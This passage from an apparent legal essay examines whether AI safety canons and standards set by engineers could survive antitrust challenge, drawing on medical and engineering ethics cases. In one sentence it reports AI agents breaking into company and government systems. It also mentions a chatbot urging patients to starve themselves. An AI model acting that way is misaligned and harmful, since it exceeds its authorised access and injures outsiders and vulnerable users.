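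O'Keefe defends a complete refusal on the ground that sellers cannot raise the price of something they do not sell. This assumes they have nothing else to sell. Suppose two developers each earn 10 a year from their current models. A new model would cost each of them 8 to train and would raise its revenue only to 12, because competition would pass most of the benefit on to customers. Each would be left with 4, but each would still build the new model to avoid losing its customers to the other. If the engineers at both companies refuse to build it, customers go without a better product, while each company keeps its 10 and so profits from the refusal without selling the new model at all.

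Plaintiffs have begun to argue along these lines. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on 18 September 2026, alleging that the companies agreed to improve their competing products more slowly. The suit concerns companies, and its claims are so far only allegations. But it shows that a plaintiff can present slower improvement itself as the injury, and Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) identifies paid subscribers as those who may have been injured.

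However, many agreements among competitors not to make something fall outside the per se rule. In a passage O'Keefe quotes from *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), the Supreme Court observed that competitors who agree on a product standard are in effect agreeing not to make, sell or buy products that don't meet it. Most lower courts nevertheless apply the rule of reason to product standards, because the standards can help buyers.

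The most useful distinction is probably whether members can still serve the customer. If a canon forbids the release of a model with a particular fault, a developer can repair the fault and sell as many copies as it likes, so the canon sets a minimum quality but does not limit quantity. A canon that forbids all models above some level of capability looks much more like an output restriction, because customers who want that capability cannot buy it, however careful the developer is.

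Felstead describes two situations in which courts have spared output restrictions from the per se rule. One is when judges have little experience with the type of arrangement, which would help the first AI safety canon to reach a court. The other is when the product could not exist unless competitors agreed on something, as sports teams must agree on the rules of a game. That exception would be much harder to use, because developers can sell models without any agreement.

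### When buyers cannot tell safe AI from unsafe AI

Even expert buyers can find it hard to judge an AI product. Sharma describes the hundreds of tools that developers built early in the COVID-19 pandemic to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. One review covered 731 of them and found five with adequate predictive performance in studies at low risk of bias. Another examined 62 and found none fit for clinical use. Hospitals had already used some of these tools on patients.

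A simple example shows why this matters to a court. Suppose a safe system is worth 100 to buyers and costs 80 to make, an unsafe one is worth 40 and costs 30, and half the systems on sale are safe. As with the careful and careless engineers, buyers who cannot tell the two apart will pay at most the average value of 70. This is less than a safe system costs to make, so the makers of safe systems leave the market. Each sale then creates 10 of value (40 − 30), whereas the sale of a safe system would have created 20 (100 − 80).

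This can also happen when the market starts with unequal shares. If a share *q* of the systems is safe, buyers will pay up to 40 + 60*q*. When *q* is below two-thirds, that is less than 80, so the safe makers drop out.

A credible standard brings the safe makers back, because buyers who trust it will pay up to 100 for a system that meets it. But if a fraction *f* of the approved systems is unsafe, buyers will pay only up to 100 − 60*f*, and the safe makers leave again once *f* exceeds one-third. At a price of 80, a maker who passes off an unsafe system as safe earns 50 on each sale. If the professional body catches one cheat in four, the penalty must exceed 200 per sale to make cheating unprofitable. Expulsion from a voluntary society might not cost an engineer nearly that much, let alone the employer.

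The example supports a standard but does not clearly support a ban. Suppose the professional body certifies the safe systems and leaves the others on sale. If competition drives prices down to cost, informed buyers gain 20 from a safe system and 10 from an unsafe one, so they choose the safe one without a ban. A ban adds nothing for them and may hurt other people. For example, a researcher who runs models on an isolated computer might value the unsafe system at 90, and would then gain 60 from it but only 20 from the safe one. A plaintiff would argue that certification is a less restrictive way to get the same benefit, which is enough to defeat the canon at the last step of the rule of reason.

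The engineers could answer that a certificate does not tell buyers enough. Sharma notes that an AI system's success at one medical task does not reliably predict success at another, so a general-purpose model might deserve a certificate for some uses and not for others. Buyers might misread or ignore such a certificate. But the Supreme Court has twice rejected the assumption that informed customers will make dangerous choices, and the engineers would need good evidence that buyers would remain uninformed.

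### When the harm falls on outsiders

Now suppose buyers value both systems at 100. The costs are still 80 and 30, but each unsafe system causes 60 in damage to people who have nothing to do with the sale.

| | Safe system | Unsafe system |
|---|---|---|
| Value to the buyer | 100 | 100 |
| Cost to make | 80 | 30 |
| Buyer's gain at cost price | 20 | 70 |
| Damage to outsiders | 0 | 60 |
| Net gain to society | 20 | 10 |

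An ethics rule against building the unsafe system would make society 10 better off and buyers 50 worse off on each sale. Because buyers fully understand what they are choosing, the rule would correct no information asymmetry, and the procompetitive justification fails.

O'Keefe concedes that the risk to the public cannot be the market failure that justifies the canon. Competitors also may not organise a boycott merely because some market failure exists. The paper cites a 1941 case in which the Supreme Court condemned dress manufacturers for boycotting shops that sold copies of their designs. Competition experts still take a similar view. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), one contributor objects to letting other kinds of benefit offset harm to competition, and says the engineers' case arguably rules this out.

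A legislature could solve the problem in the example by making developers pay for the damage. The unsafe system would then cost 90, buyers would gain only 10 from it, and they would switch to the safe one without any agreement among engineers. But a developer with assets of only 30 can pay for only half the damage. Its unsafe system effectively costs 60, and buyers still gain 40, so they keep buying it. Liability therefore works worst for the largest disasters, which is one reason to want a professional rule as well.

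Catastrophic risk looks more like this second example than the first. Gosier recounts that in 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the technology company Hugging Face, reportedly breached an Australian government health portal, and tried to hack into the US Education Department's website. The victims were not harmed as buyers of an unsafe product. Similarly, a model that helped someone make a biological weapon would mostly injure people who had never used it, and the customer might have no complaint about its quality. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* likewise describes a race in which companies cut corners for profit while the rest of society bears the consequences.

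Making buyers liable for damage could make some of these risks similar to the first example. If buyers expect to pay for all 60 of the damage, the unsafe system is worth only 40 to them. If they also cannot tell which systems are unsafe, they need a standard, as the buyers in that example did. Partial liability may be enough, since informed buyers prefer the safe system once they expect to pay more than 50. Courts might therefore accept this justification for a canon against agents that break into other people's computers, because victims could sue a business that deploys such an agent. The same reasoning gives little support to a canon against systems that risk a disaster too large for any buyer to pay for.

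The engineers might also argue that consumers are members of the public. Suppose that everyone buys an unsafe system and the damage spreads evenly. Each person gains 70 as a buyer and loses 60 as a victim, for a net gain of 10. If everyone bought safe systems, each person would gain 20, so the canon would benefit consumers as a group. Yet each person would still choose the unsafe system, because one person's purchase adds almost nothing to that person's own danger. The economics is sound, but the civil engineers could have made much the same argument, since their clients also drive over other people's bridges. The Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for public safety.

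Some dangers do fall mainly on users. Sharma mentions an eating disorder association's chatbot that encouraged patients to starve themselves. A canon against that kind of failure would fit O'Keefe's argument quite well. But the argument is weakest for catastrophic risks, which give engineers the most reason to want a canon.

### Whether the engineers gain from the rule

O'Keefe says only that the engineers "arguably" have no financial interest. A salaried engineer who refuses to build a dangerous model does not obviously make money from refusing, and may lose their job. But frontier developers pay extremely well. Felstead cites a report that Meta hired one engineer from Apple with a pay package worth over $200 million. Engineers whose pay includes shares in their employer have a stake in its profits.

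Owning shares in an employer can give an engineer a financial reason to support a canon or to oppose it. An engineer with $5 million in shares gains $100,000 if a canon requires tests that the employer already runs and a smaller rival cannot afford, and this raises the employer's value by 2%. The same engineer loses $500,000 if the canon delays the employer's next model and lowers the employer's value by 10%. A vote for the canon in the second case is good evidence that the engineer is disinterested, and better evidence than a vote by someone with no shares. A court would want to know which companies' employees supported the canon and how they expected it to affect those companies.

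Engineers without shares can also benefit, because a rule that a qualified member must approve every release creates work for qualified members. Sharma reports that doctors have used their control of licensing boards to limit entry to medicine, and a plaintiff would suggest that AI engineers had the same aim.

Critics already suspect the companies of self-interest. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls their request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". The Trump administration called it "moat-digging", an attempt to keep rivals out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Both criticisms are aimed at companies. Engineers who organised independently could fairly say that the criticisms don't apply to them, but this would be harder to argue if their employers paid for the professional body.

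The argument can survive without this premise. The Californian dentists had a financial interest in their advertising rules, as O'Keefe points out, and the Court still gave them a fuller hearing. Disinterest does reduce a judge's suspicion, so a professional body could help itself by publishing the shareholdings of those who draft the canon, asking members with large stakes to abstain, and giving votes to outsiders. Sincerity alone would help less, because an honestly motivated agreement can still be an unreasonable restraint. The consumers suing the four AI companies do not need to allege that the safety concerns are fake, and Stan reports that they do not.

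### Four drafts of a safety canon

A court would judge the particular rule rather than the general aim of safety, so the rule's wording matters a great deal, as does whether members must obey it. The leading example is the Seventh Circuit's *Schachar v. American Academy of Ophthalmology* (1989). In 1980 the academy, which had more than 9,400 members, issued a press release calling a new operation for short sight "experimental" and urging caution until researchers knew more. Eight eye surgeons who performed the operation sued. The appeals court held that the case should never have gone to trial, because there can be "no restraint of trade without a restraint". The academy had not told its members to stop performing the operation, disciplined anyone or asked hospitals to refuse permission for it. One of the eight surgeons performed 1,181 of the operations in 1982 and 1,314 the following year.

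An advisory canon is therefore much safer than a binding one, provided that it really is advisory. The Virginia lawyers also called their fee schedule advisory, but they lost because members had reason to fear discipline for ignoring it. The table ranks four possible drafts. The grades are inferred from the cases, on the assumption that engineers adopt the canon independently of their employers.

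| Draft | Risk if advisory | Risk if binding | Main legal danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose known hazards | Very low | Low | Passing commercial secrets to rivals |
| Approve only tested systems | Very low | Low to moderate | Tests that only large companies can afford |
| Refuse to build systems that fail an evaluation | Low | Moderate to high | Group boycott |
| Stop all work above a capability level | Moderate | Very high | Output restriction |

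A duty to disclose known hazards helps buyers compare products, as the Court hoped the dentists' rules might, and buyers can still choose the riskier system. But the way members disclose hazards can raise competition concerns. Felstead lists the exchange of competitively sensitive information among the practices that worry competition authorities, so engineers should describe the hazard to buyers or the public and leave out launch dates and prices.

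A rule that members approve only tested systems does not forbid any product, but it adds a cost that may be trivial for a large developer and ruinous for a small one. The professional body would be in a stronger position if it accepted any sound testing method rather than requiring members to buy one company's service. It should also be able to explain what a buyer can learn from each test.

The rule against building systems that fail an evaluation comes closest to the canon in O'Keefe's paper. A plaintiff would call it a group boycott because members would be withholding their work together. Felstead thinks an independent auditor and objective, non-discretionary evaluations could help make a colourable case for applying the rule of reason when companies agree to pause. Engineers could adopt both features. They should also apply the rule to each system based on its own results, because an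 agreement to stop work at one company when another company's model fails looks more like a restriction of output.

The risk would also depend on what the evaluation tests. If it tests whether an agent deletes its customers' files, the engineers can say they are protecting buyers from a fault that buyers cannot see. They may be unable to claim any benefit to buyers from testing whether a model could help a stranger make a weapon, even though that danger is much worse.

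A binding rule to stop all work above a capability level would be very hard to defend. It would apply even to a model that had passed every safety test, so the engineers could not say that they were removing defective products. It would also prevent fully informed customers from buying what they wanted. A court might condemn such a rule per se, without considering alternatives. If it did consider them, the rule against systems that fail an evaluation would be an obvious less restrictive option.

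A capability limit carries some legal risk even if it is only advice. The Seventh Circuit observed that in a market with thousands of eye surgeons, someone else will step in if one surgeon stops. There are far fewer frontier developers. If a professional body recommended a halt and the leading companies all stopped within days, a plaintiff could ask the court to infer that they had agreed to stop. The complaint against the four AI companies describes an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and Stan found that its factual sources were executives' own statements and press reports.

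## What medical and engineering codes show

Doctors and engineers already follow ethics rules about safe practice that a safety canon could copy. *Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* suggests that the best way to defend the canon in court is to compare it with medical rules against unscientific treatment. It relies on a 1983 ruling that courts should apply the rule of reason to one such rule, adopted by the American Medical Association (AMA). The paper does not mention that the AMA lost the case in 1990.

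### The doctors' boycott of chiropractors

Principle 3 of the AMA's ethics code required doctors to use methods of healing with a scientific basis and not to associate professionally with anyone who did otherwise. In 1963 the AMA set up a Committee on Quackery, mainly to contain and then eliminate chiropractic, a treatment based on manipulating the spine. In 1966 the AMA declared chiropractic an "unscientific cult", which made it unethical under Principle 3 for a doctor to refer patients to a chiropractor, accept referrals from one, or teach at a chiropractic college.

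The boycott reached beyond the AMA's members. The AMA appointed a third of the board that accredited hospitals, and the board warned that any hospital that let chiropractors use its facilities would "very probably" lose its accreditation. Hospitals refused to let chiropractors treat patients on their wards or use their laboratories and X-ray departments. No law in the five states where the plaintiffs had practised required hospitals to refuse X-ray or laboratory services.

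Chiropractors sued in 1976, and after an eight-week trial a jury found for the doctors. In 1983 the Seventh Circuit overturned the verdict because the trial judge's instructions had left the jury unsure which motives could excuse a boycott. The appeals court distinguished three possible motives: making more money, protecting the public from a dangerous practice, and avoiding the risk to their own patients' health of sharing care with people who rejected scientific method.

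The court also held that the jury should not have had the option of condemning the boycott per se. In its view, a boycott is illegal per se only if it enforces some other agreement that is itself illegal per se, such as price fixing, and the doctors were not trying to dictate anyone's prices. It added that a canon about scientific method raised "questions of sufficient delicacy and novelty" to deserve a fuller hearing. It then allowed a value other than competition to count, which the Supreme Court had refused to do for the engineers' ban on bidding. If the chiropractors proved that Principle 3 restricted competition, the doctors could still win by proving that:

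1. they were genuinely concerned about scientific method in the care of their own patients;
2. this concern was objectively reasonable;
3. it was their dominant motive for adopting and applying the canon; and
4. they could not have satisfied it adequately in a way that restricted competition less.

This "patient-care defence" did not extend to the public at large. The court accepted that doctors can judge better than most people whether chiropractic is dangerous, and said they were free to take their concerns to legislators. But even genuine, well-informed concern for people they had no specific responsibility to treat did not justify economic pressure on a competing profession.

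That limit would exclude much of what worries AI engineers, because many of the people at risk neither employ the engineers nor use the product. Even under this unusually generous test, a court could reject a canon against catastrophic risk for the same reason the court in the doctors' case rejected their concern for the public.

### Why the patient-care defence failed

At the second trial the chiropractors dropped their claim for damages and asked only for an injunction. The judge heard the case without a jury, found that the AMA had proved only half of what its defence required, and ruled against it in 1987. The Seventh Circuit upheld the decision in 1990.

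| What the AMA had to prove | Result | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Its concern was genuine | Proved, though the judge had doubts | It had attacked other unscientific treatments too |
| Its concern was reasonable | Not proved | Its committee had evidence that chiropractic worked for some problems |
| Its concern was the dominant motive | Proved | Scientific method mattered more to it than money, though money played some part |
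| No less restrictive means would do | Not proved | It offered no evidence about public education or any other alternative |

The AMA had plenty of material suggesting that chiropractic was unscientific. But its committee also had evidence that chiropractors treated some conditions, including back injuries, better than doctors did. The trial judge found that the committee's members were not open-minded about this evidence, and that at some point during the boycott a reasonable concern could no longer have justified shunning the whole profession. The courts did not decide whether chiropractic was scientific, saying they were not equipped to.

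The AMA also made the argument that O'Keefe would later make for AI engineers. It said that patients cannot judge the quality of medical care, so they need doctors with a reputation for using scientifically valid treatments. It argued that doctors protected that reputation and gave patients useful information by refusing to associate with chiropractors. The Seventh Circuit called this argument "not unpersuasive in the abstract", but agreed with the trial judge that the evidence was speculative. The AMA's economist had neither conducted nor read any study of whether the boycott informed patients, and testified that nobody could study Principle 3's benefits to competition.

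Unlike the FTC in the Californian dentists' case, the chiropractors had proved harm to competition. The AMA's members received about half of all fees paid to health care providers, and their boycott had deprived patients of referrals and forced chiropractors to buy their own X-ray equipment. Against such evidence, a plausible theory about uninformed buyers is unlikely to be a sufficient defense.

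Anyone who relies on the 1983 ruling should therefore expect a hearing and prepare for it before adopting a canon. A body of AI engineers could survey buyers to find out which faults they overlook, test whether warnings or certificates solve the problem, keep a record of the results, and set a date to reconsider the canon as the evidence changes. It would also do better to judge individual systems than to condemn a class of developers. If its members refused to work with any company that lets the public download its models, they would reject some models that may be safe. That refusal would resemble a boycott of all chiropractors, including those who treated back problems well.

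Courts might no longer accept the defence, however carefully a professional body prepares. By 1990 the chiropractors were arguing that three later Supreme Court decisions had implicitly rejected it. The Seventh Circuit acknowledged that these decisions might cast doubt on the defence, but left the question open because the AMA had failed to meet the defence's requirements. The AMA had dropped Principle 3 in 1980, but the courts found that the boycott was still harming chiropractors' reputations and incomes, and ordered the AMA to publicise the injunction widely.

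### Advertising bans and employment contracts

Meanwhile, in December 1975, the FTC had complained that other parts of the AMA's code unreasonably restricted advertising and solicitation. According to the FTC (2015), the ban on advertising stopped doctors from giving patients truthful information about prices, opening hours or home visits. It especially hurt health maintenance organisations, a new kind of health plan that patients would not hear of unless it advertised.

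The AMA feared that advertising would lead to deception. The FTC agreed that a profession may guard against deception, but rejected the claim that this required a ban on nearly all advertising. A study of optometrists that FTC staff published in 1980 supported the agency's view. The staff compared cities with different rules, measuring the thoroughness of eye examinations, the accuracy of prescriptions and the workmanship of the glasses. Prices were lower where some optometrists advertised, and quality was about the same.

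The code's rules on contracts have more in common with a safety canon. They barred doctors from selling their services on terms that might interfere with their medical judgement or lower the quality of care. Under this principle, the AMA restricted how health plans could pay doctors, objected to plans that limited a patient's choice of doctor, and opposed ownership or management by non-doctors. The FTC found that these restrictions limited competition from group health plans and hospitals. In *American Medical Association v. Federal Trade Commission* (1980), the Second Circuit enforced the FTC's order with some changes. The Supreme Court divided equally in 1982, which left that decision in place.

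AI engineers might want a similar rule, under which members could work only for companies that give engineers the final say over a release. The rule would be meant to protect technical judgement from commercial pressure, as doctors claimed theirs did. But it would also prevent companies from competing with different forms of management, and a plaintiff challenging it could cite the AMA case.

The AMA argued that its guidelines only advised local medical societies. It had taken no formal action on these matters since 1955, when it cleared a New York doctor accused of seeking patients through a health plan's advertisements. The Second Circuit rejected the argument because the AMA had intended and expected local societies to enforce the limits and had told them how. Judge Mansfield dissented, arguing that the AMA had already begun to revise its rules and had hardly ever enforced the old ones.

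The eye surgeons' academy in *Schachar* was in a much stronger position because it had not disciplined its members or arranged for anyone else to do so. The Seventh Circuit reasoned that calling an operation "experimental" could reduce patients' demand for it but did not limit surgeons' ability to perform it. If the academy was wrong, its critics could publish their own views. The academy's president had wanted to stop the operation from spreading, but hostility without an anticompetitive effect is not illegal.

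A professional body could therefore publish a blunt opinion that a type of AI agent is experimental and that hospitals should wait for more research, without having to prove to a court that the opinion was correct. The legal risk would grow if the body also asked cloud providers not to run the agent, or insurers not to cover it, and they agreed.

The FTC's order also left the AMA free to enforce reasonable rules against deceptive claims. The Second Circuit loosened the order further, requiring only that the AMA reasonably believe a claim to be deceptive. By analogy, a professional body could discipline an engineer who tells customers that a model passed a safety test when it did not. Such a rule is modest, but the medical cases support it better than they support a refusal to build the model.

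### Evidence of danger in the surgeons' case

Robert Koefoot, a Nebraska surgeon, left some patients' daily care after their operations to doctors who were not surgeons. The American College of Surgeons called this "itinerant surgery" and expelled him for it. He and several other Nebraska doctors and hospitals sued, arguing among other things that the college's rule was a boycott and a way to divide the market. In *Koefoot v. American College of Surgeons* (1987), the US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois held before trial that the rule of reason applied. The court called the college's rule a "facially legitimate" ethical canon because it set a standard of care and did not refer to surgeons' economic interests.

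*Antitrust-compliant AI industry self-regulation* cites this ruling in support of a safety canon, but the rest of the ruling is less helpful to that argument. The US District Court for the Northern District of Illinois refused to let the college use the patient-care defence. The court read the 1983 decision as an exception for Principle 3 and for disputes about scientific method. Koefoot and the college had the same scientific training and disagreed only about who should care for a patient after surgery.

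The college also planned to present extensive evidence that itinerant surgery was dangerous. Judge Rovner said she would "severely limit" this evidence because it was two steps removed from the legal question. Proof of danger could suggest that the surgeons had meant to protect patients, and that motive could suggest that their rule had not harmed competition. But the danger might impress jurors so much that they forgot to consider competition.

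The same approach could badly damage a defence of AI safety rules. A judge might admit only a little of the engineers' evidence that a system could cause a disaster, even if it came from years of research. The judge would be more likely to admit evidence that buyers cannot detect a fault, because that bears directly on whether the canon makes the market work better.

### The engineer's duty to the public

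Engineering codes go further than Principle 3, because they expressly protect people who are not clients. The code of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) requires members to "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". If someone overrules an engineer's judgement in a way that endangers life or property, the engineer must notify the employer or client and any other appropriate authority.

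The code also bars NSPE's members from completing, signing or sealing plans that don't meet the applicable engineering standards. If a client or employer insists, they must notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project. A licensed engineer seals a finished plan with a personal stamp to take professional responsibility for it, and public authorities commonly require the seal before they approve a building.

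NSPE's Board of Ethical Review publishes opinions on how the code applies to particular situations. In *Public Health, Safety and Welfare* (Case 08-12), an electrical engineer at a state university specified the emergency exit lights that the building code required for a warehouse being converted into an office. An administrator with no technical training, who had underestimated the cost, told the engineer to omit the lights and called the engineer disruptive for refusing. The board concluded that the engineer had to stand firm and take the matter above both the administrator and the engineer's immediate manager.

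The same opinion cites an earlier case about a state environmental engineer who believed that a proposed power plant would break air pollution rules. The engineer's superior wanted a quick permit, but the state licensing board warned the engineer that preparing an unlawful permit could lead to the suspension or loss of their licence. NSPE's board said the engineer was right to refuse to issue the permit but should not withdraw from the project, because the public needed someone there to "stick to their guns". The department authorised the permit anyway.

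The case closest to AI development is *Public Health and Safety* (Case 15-4), which concerns software. A licensed engineer worked for a company that made pollution monitors for power generators. The engineer's code would have made the monitors understate pollution at peak demand, and the generators would have reported the false figures to the government. The company said this would make the equipment last longer. The board accepted that customers might benefit but held that the engineer could not ethically write the code. It said the engineer should offer to develop an accurate version, and should report the fault if the company used the original without disclosing it.

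The board asked for less in *Public Health, Safety, and Welfare* (Case 16-5), which involved a consultant to a company considering a driverless car. The consultant's team had to advise whether, in an unavoidable crash, the car should put its passengers' safety first or minimise the harm to everyone involved. The board said the consultant should state all safety concerns clearly, look for technical ways to reduce the risks and, if necessary, propose further study before anyone used the system. The consultant also had to say that the car's prime ethical obligation was to minimise harm to people. The board did not require the consultant to resign if the company disagreed.

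An older case in the same opinion involves a dilemma AI developers would recognise. An engineer had tested software for facilities such as nuclear plants, and it met existing safety standards, but a standards body was about to release stricter ones that the software might fail. More tests would take at least six months, cost a great deal and put the client at a competitive disadvantage. The board decided that the engineer should recommend the tests and explain why they were needed, so that the company could make an informed choice.

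These opinions suggest that the duty to refuse depends on having a clear standard. Leaving out the exit lights would have broken a building code, and the monitors would have defeated pollution reporting. Engineers had no settled rule to apply to the driverless car or the software facing draft standards, and the board asked them to give honest advice. AI engineers more often lack a settled rule. A canon requiring them to refuse unsafe work will be hard to apply until they agree on what a safe system must do.

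Engineers' paramount duty to the public also conflicts with the Seventh Circuit's reasoning about chiropractors, because the court refused to accept concern for the public as an excuse. O'Keefe knew of no plaintiff who had used competition law to challenge any rule of engineering ethics other than the ban on bidding, and thinks this suggests that similar AI canons would be fairly safe from such challenges.

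The lack of lawsuits is weaker evidence than it seems. If the law requires exit lights, a client loses little when an engineer's ethics code requires them too. A plaintiff would struggle to show that the code, rather than the law, prevented the sale of a design without them. But if AI engineers refused to build a system that the law allows, their ethics code might be the only thing keeping it off the market.

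### The exemption for manufacturers' employees

The engineers' code is strongest where the law requires a licensed person to do the work. Every US state licenses engineers, but most exempt some or all manufacturers' employees who work on their employer's own products. This "industrial exemption" is one reason most American engineers have no licence. California's version also covers research and development companies but excludes civil engineering.

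The usual justification for the exemption is that liability law and product regulation hold manufacturers responsible for their products, so the state does not need to supervise each designer. A company that sells a faulty engine also has more money to compensate victims than the engineer who designed it. But the exemption leaves the individual engineer with less power to stop a dangerous design. The engineer in the pollution case happened to have a licence, but an unlicensed colleague might have written the same code without risking one.

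An employer can often get around a few principled refusals. Suppose a company needs one person to finish an unsafe system, and ten engineers could do it. If each has a 90% chance of refusing, independently of the others, there is still about a 65% chance that at least one will agree (1 − 0.9<sup>10</sup>). With 50 engineers, the chance is more than 99%. If the threat of losing a licence raised each engineer's chance of refusing to 99.9%, the chance that at least one of the 50 would agree would fall to about 5%. In practice, engineers influence one another, and a leading researcher is harder to replace than a draughtsman.

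NSPE has asked for more licensed engineers in one exempt field, driverless cars. Michigan SPE's *NSPE releases policy on Autonomous Vehicles* quotes its view that these engineers should play a critical role in design and manufacturing because they understand the engineering and have a duty to the public. The same argument could apply to AI. But a state that wanted to license AI engineers, as Sharma proposes, would also have to narrow its industrial exemption. Otherwise, many of the people building frontier models might not need the licence.

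### The computing societies' codes

Computing already has professional codes that apply to AI engineers. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), an international society of computer scientists and programmers, revised its code in 2018. The code tells members to avoid harm and to take "extraordinary care" over the risks of machine learning systems. If nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, members must reassess it frequently while people use it, or it should not be deployed. Members should report signs of danger, and may need to blow the whistle if their leaders do nothing.

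The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a larger engineering society that also writes technical standards, uses the civil engineers' language. Its members promise to hold the public's safety, health and welfare paramount and to disclose promptly anything that might endanger the public or the environment. Much of a safety canon is therefore already written, but these codes lack the institutions and procedures that support medical and engineering ethics.

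| | Medicine | Licensed engineering | ACM and IEEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whom the rules bind | AMA members, with separate state rules for all doctors | NSPE members, with separate state rules for all licensed engineers | Members of each society |
| Most severe professional penalty | Loss of the licence to practise | Loss of the licence to practise | Expulsion from the society |
| Standard of care | Medical custom, which courts apply in malpractice cases | Building codes and engineering standards | Broad duties, with few settled tests for AI |
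| Usual client | A patient | A client or employer, but the public comes first | An employer, whose customers may be unknown to the engineer |
| Legal backing | Licensing and malpractice law | Licensing law and compulsory seals | None, unless a law or contract adopts the code |

Neither computing society can stop an engineer from building AI. The AMA could do far more damage to chiropractors because hospitals wanted accreditation and doctors cared about their standing. The computing societies have less leverage, so their codes create less legal risk. A society that only states broad duties has a good chance of relying on *Schachar*, but if employers started to require membership, expulsion could end an engineer's career. The code would then deter bad practice more effectively, and a court would have more reason to treat it as a restraint of trade.

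A vague duty, such as a duty to take extraordinary care, leaves each engineer to decide what it requires, so two companies can release very different products without either engineer breaking the code. A rule that names a test and a passing score would be easier to enforce, but it would leave companies less room to compete on different approaches to safety.

NSPE's work on AI has so far focused partly on engineers who use it. PE Matters (2025) announced five new review-board cases, including one on AI in engineering practice. The questions in that case, which NSPE published, are whether an engineer acted ethically by reviewing an AI tool's design documents only "at a high level", and whether the client should have known about the tool. These questions are easier to settle under an existing code than the question of whether to build a powerful model, because a licensed engineer still takes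 responsibility for the plans and a client still pays for them.

### Whether AI ethics can work like medical ethics

Brent Mittelstadt, an Oxford researcher in data ethics, doubts that AI can simply borrow from medicine. In *Principles Alone Cannot Guarantee Ethical AI* (2019), Mittelstadt argues that AI development lacks four things that help medical principles to work:

1. **Common aims and fiduciary duties.** Doctors broadly share the aim of helping patients and must put their patients' interests first. AI developers work for companies whose interests may conflict with those of users and the public.
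2. **A professional history.** Medicine has long traditions about what a good doctor does. AI developers come from many fields and have no comparable shared culture.
3. **Proven methods.** Hospitals have ethics committees, detailed guidance and long experience of applying principles to cases. AI developers have few tested ways to turn a word such as "fairness" into a design decision.
4. **Accountability.** Patients can sue negligent doctors, and licensing boards can stop them from practising. AI developers face much weaker professional penalties.

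The AMA's history gives some reason to question the first contrast. The Second Circuit noted that the association amended its articles in 1902 to make safeguarding the profession's "material interests" one of its objectives. The AMA spent decades restricting advertising and how doctors could work for health plans. Doctors may have shared the aim of helping patients, but they also shared an interest in limiting competition. Their fiduciary duties did not prevent these restrictions, and the FTC and the courts had to act to change them.

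Engineering is also a closer comparison than medicine. Most AI engineers have an employer rather than a patient, as did the engineer who was told to remove the exit lights. NSPE's code requires engineers to serve their employers faithfully, but to put public safety first when the two duties conflict. An AI professional body could adopt the same priorities without inventing a doctor-patient relationship. Its members would still lack the building codes and compulsory seals that help engineers insist on putting safety first.

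Other writers are more optimistic about codes. Carissa Véliz, a philosopher at Oxford, argued in *Three Things Digital Ethics Can Learn from Medical Ethics* (2019) that technology companies should imitate medicine's codes, its ethics committees and its respect for autonomy. Medicine had to develop these institutions too, so their absence from AI does not show that AI cannot have them. Elizabeth Seger, in *In Defence of Principlism in AI Ethics and Governance* (2022), accepts that broad principles make poor design instructions. Seger thinks their main value lies in shaping developers' working culture, by affecting what developers discuss and expect of one another.

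Seger's reply is a persuasive defence of having principles, but it does not solve the accountability problem. Even if a shared culture led most engineers to raise concerns, an employer could still find one who would not. Mittelstadt recommends licensing the developers of high-risk AI and focusing more on the ethics of organisations than on the ethics of individual professionals. A professional body can write and teach a code without help from the state, but it cannot stop a company from giving the work to non-members.

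## Technical safety standards set by private bodies

A technical standard applies to a product regardless of who builds it, whereas an employer can avoid an ethics code by giving the work to someone who has not accepted the code. If a standard required that an AI agent never delete its customers' files, a developer could still sell an agent that did not comply, but not to customers who insist on the standard.

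Courts treat standards more leniently than most agreements among rivals, even though the Supreme Court recognised in *Allied Tube* that a standard is implicitly an agreement not to make some products. One reason is that standards save buyers money. Suppose 100 hospitals are each choosing among five AI products, and a proper test costs a hospital $50,000 per product. If every hospital tested all five, the total cost would be $25 million. If one laboratory tested each product thoroughly for $200,000 and published the results, the total would be $1 million. Another reason is that a maker whose product fails a test learns what to fix, whereas an engineer expelled by a professional body loses a credential and perhaps a livelihood.

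### From maple floors to refrigerators

In *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp (2026) traces the Supreme Court's approval of private standards to *Maple Flooring Manufacturers' Association v. United States* (1925). The association's 22 members made about 70% of the country's maple, beech and birch flooring. The case gives standards only modest support, because they were not in dispute. The government accepted that the association's work on standardising flooring was useful, and objected to its members' exchange of figures on costs, freight and sales. The Court held that the members could share these figures as long as they did not agree on prices or output.

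*Radiant Burners, Inc. v. Peoples Gas Light & Coke Co.* (1961) concerned the American Gas Association, which tested gas appliances and gave its seal of approval to those that passed. The association twice refused the seal to a company that made a ceramic burner for heating homes. The company alleged that the association did not test objectively, that competitors influenced the results, and that gas utilities belonging to the association refused to supply gas for its burners, so customers could not run them. Lower courts dismissed the complaint because the company had not alleged harm to the general public. The Supreme Court reinstated it, treating the alleged refusal to supply gas as the kind of boycott that is illegal per se.

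Courts now apply the rule of reason to genuine standards, and Hovenkamp considers *Eliason Corp. v. National Sanitation Foundation* (1980) the leading decision. The foundation wrote construction standards for commercial refrigerators, and a manufacturer sued after the foundation rejected a design. The Sixth Circuit appeals court ruled for the foundation, noting that manufacturers could consult the standards before putting a product on the market and that states could draw on them when writing their own safety rules. To win, a challenger had to show that the foundation had discriminated against it in favour of its competitors, or that the foundation's conduct as a whole was "manifestly anticompetitive and unreasonable".

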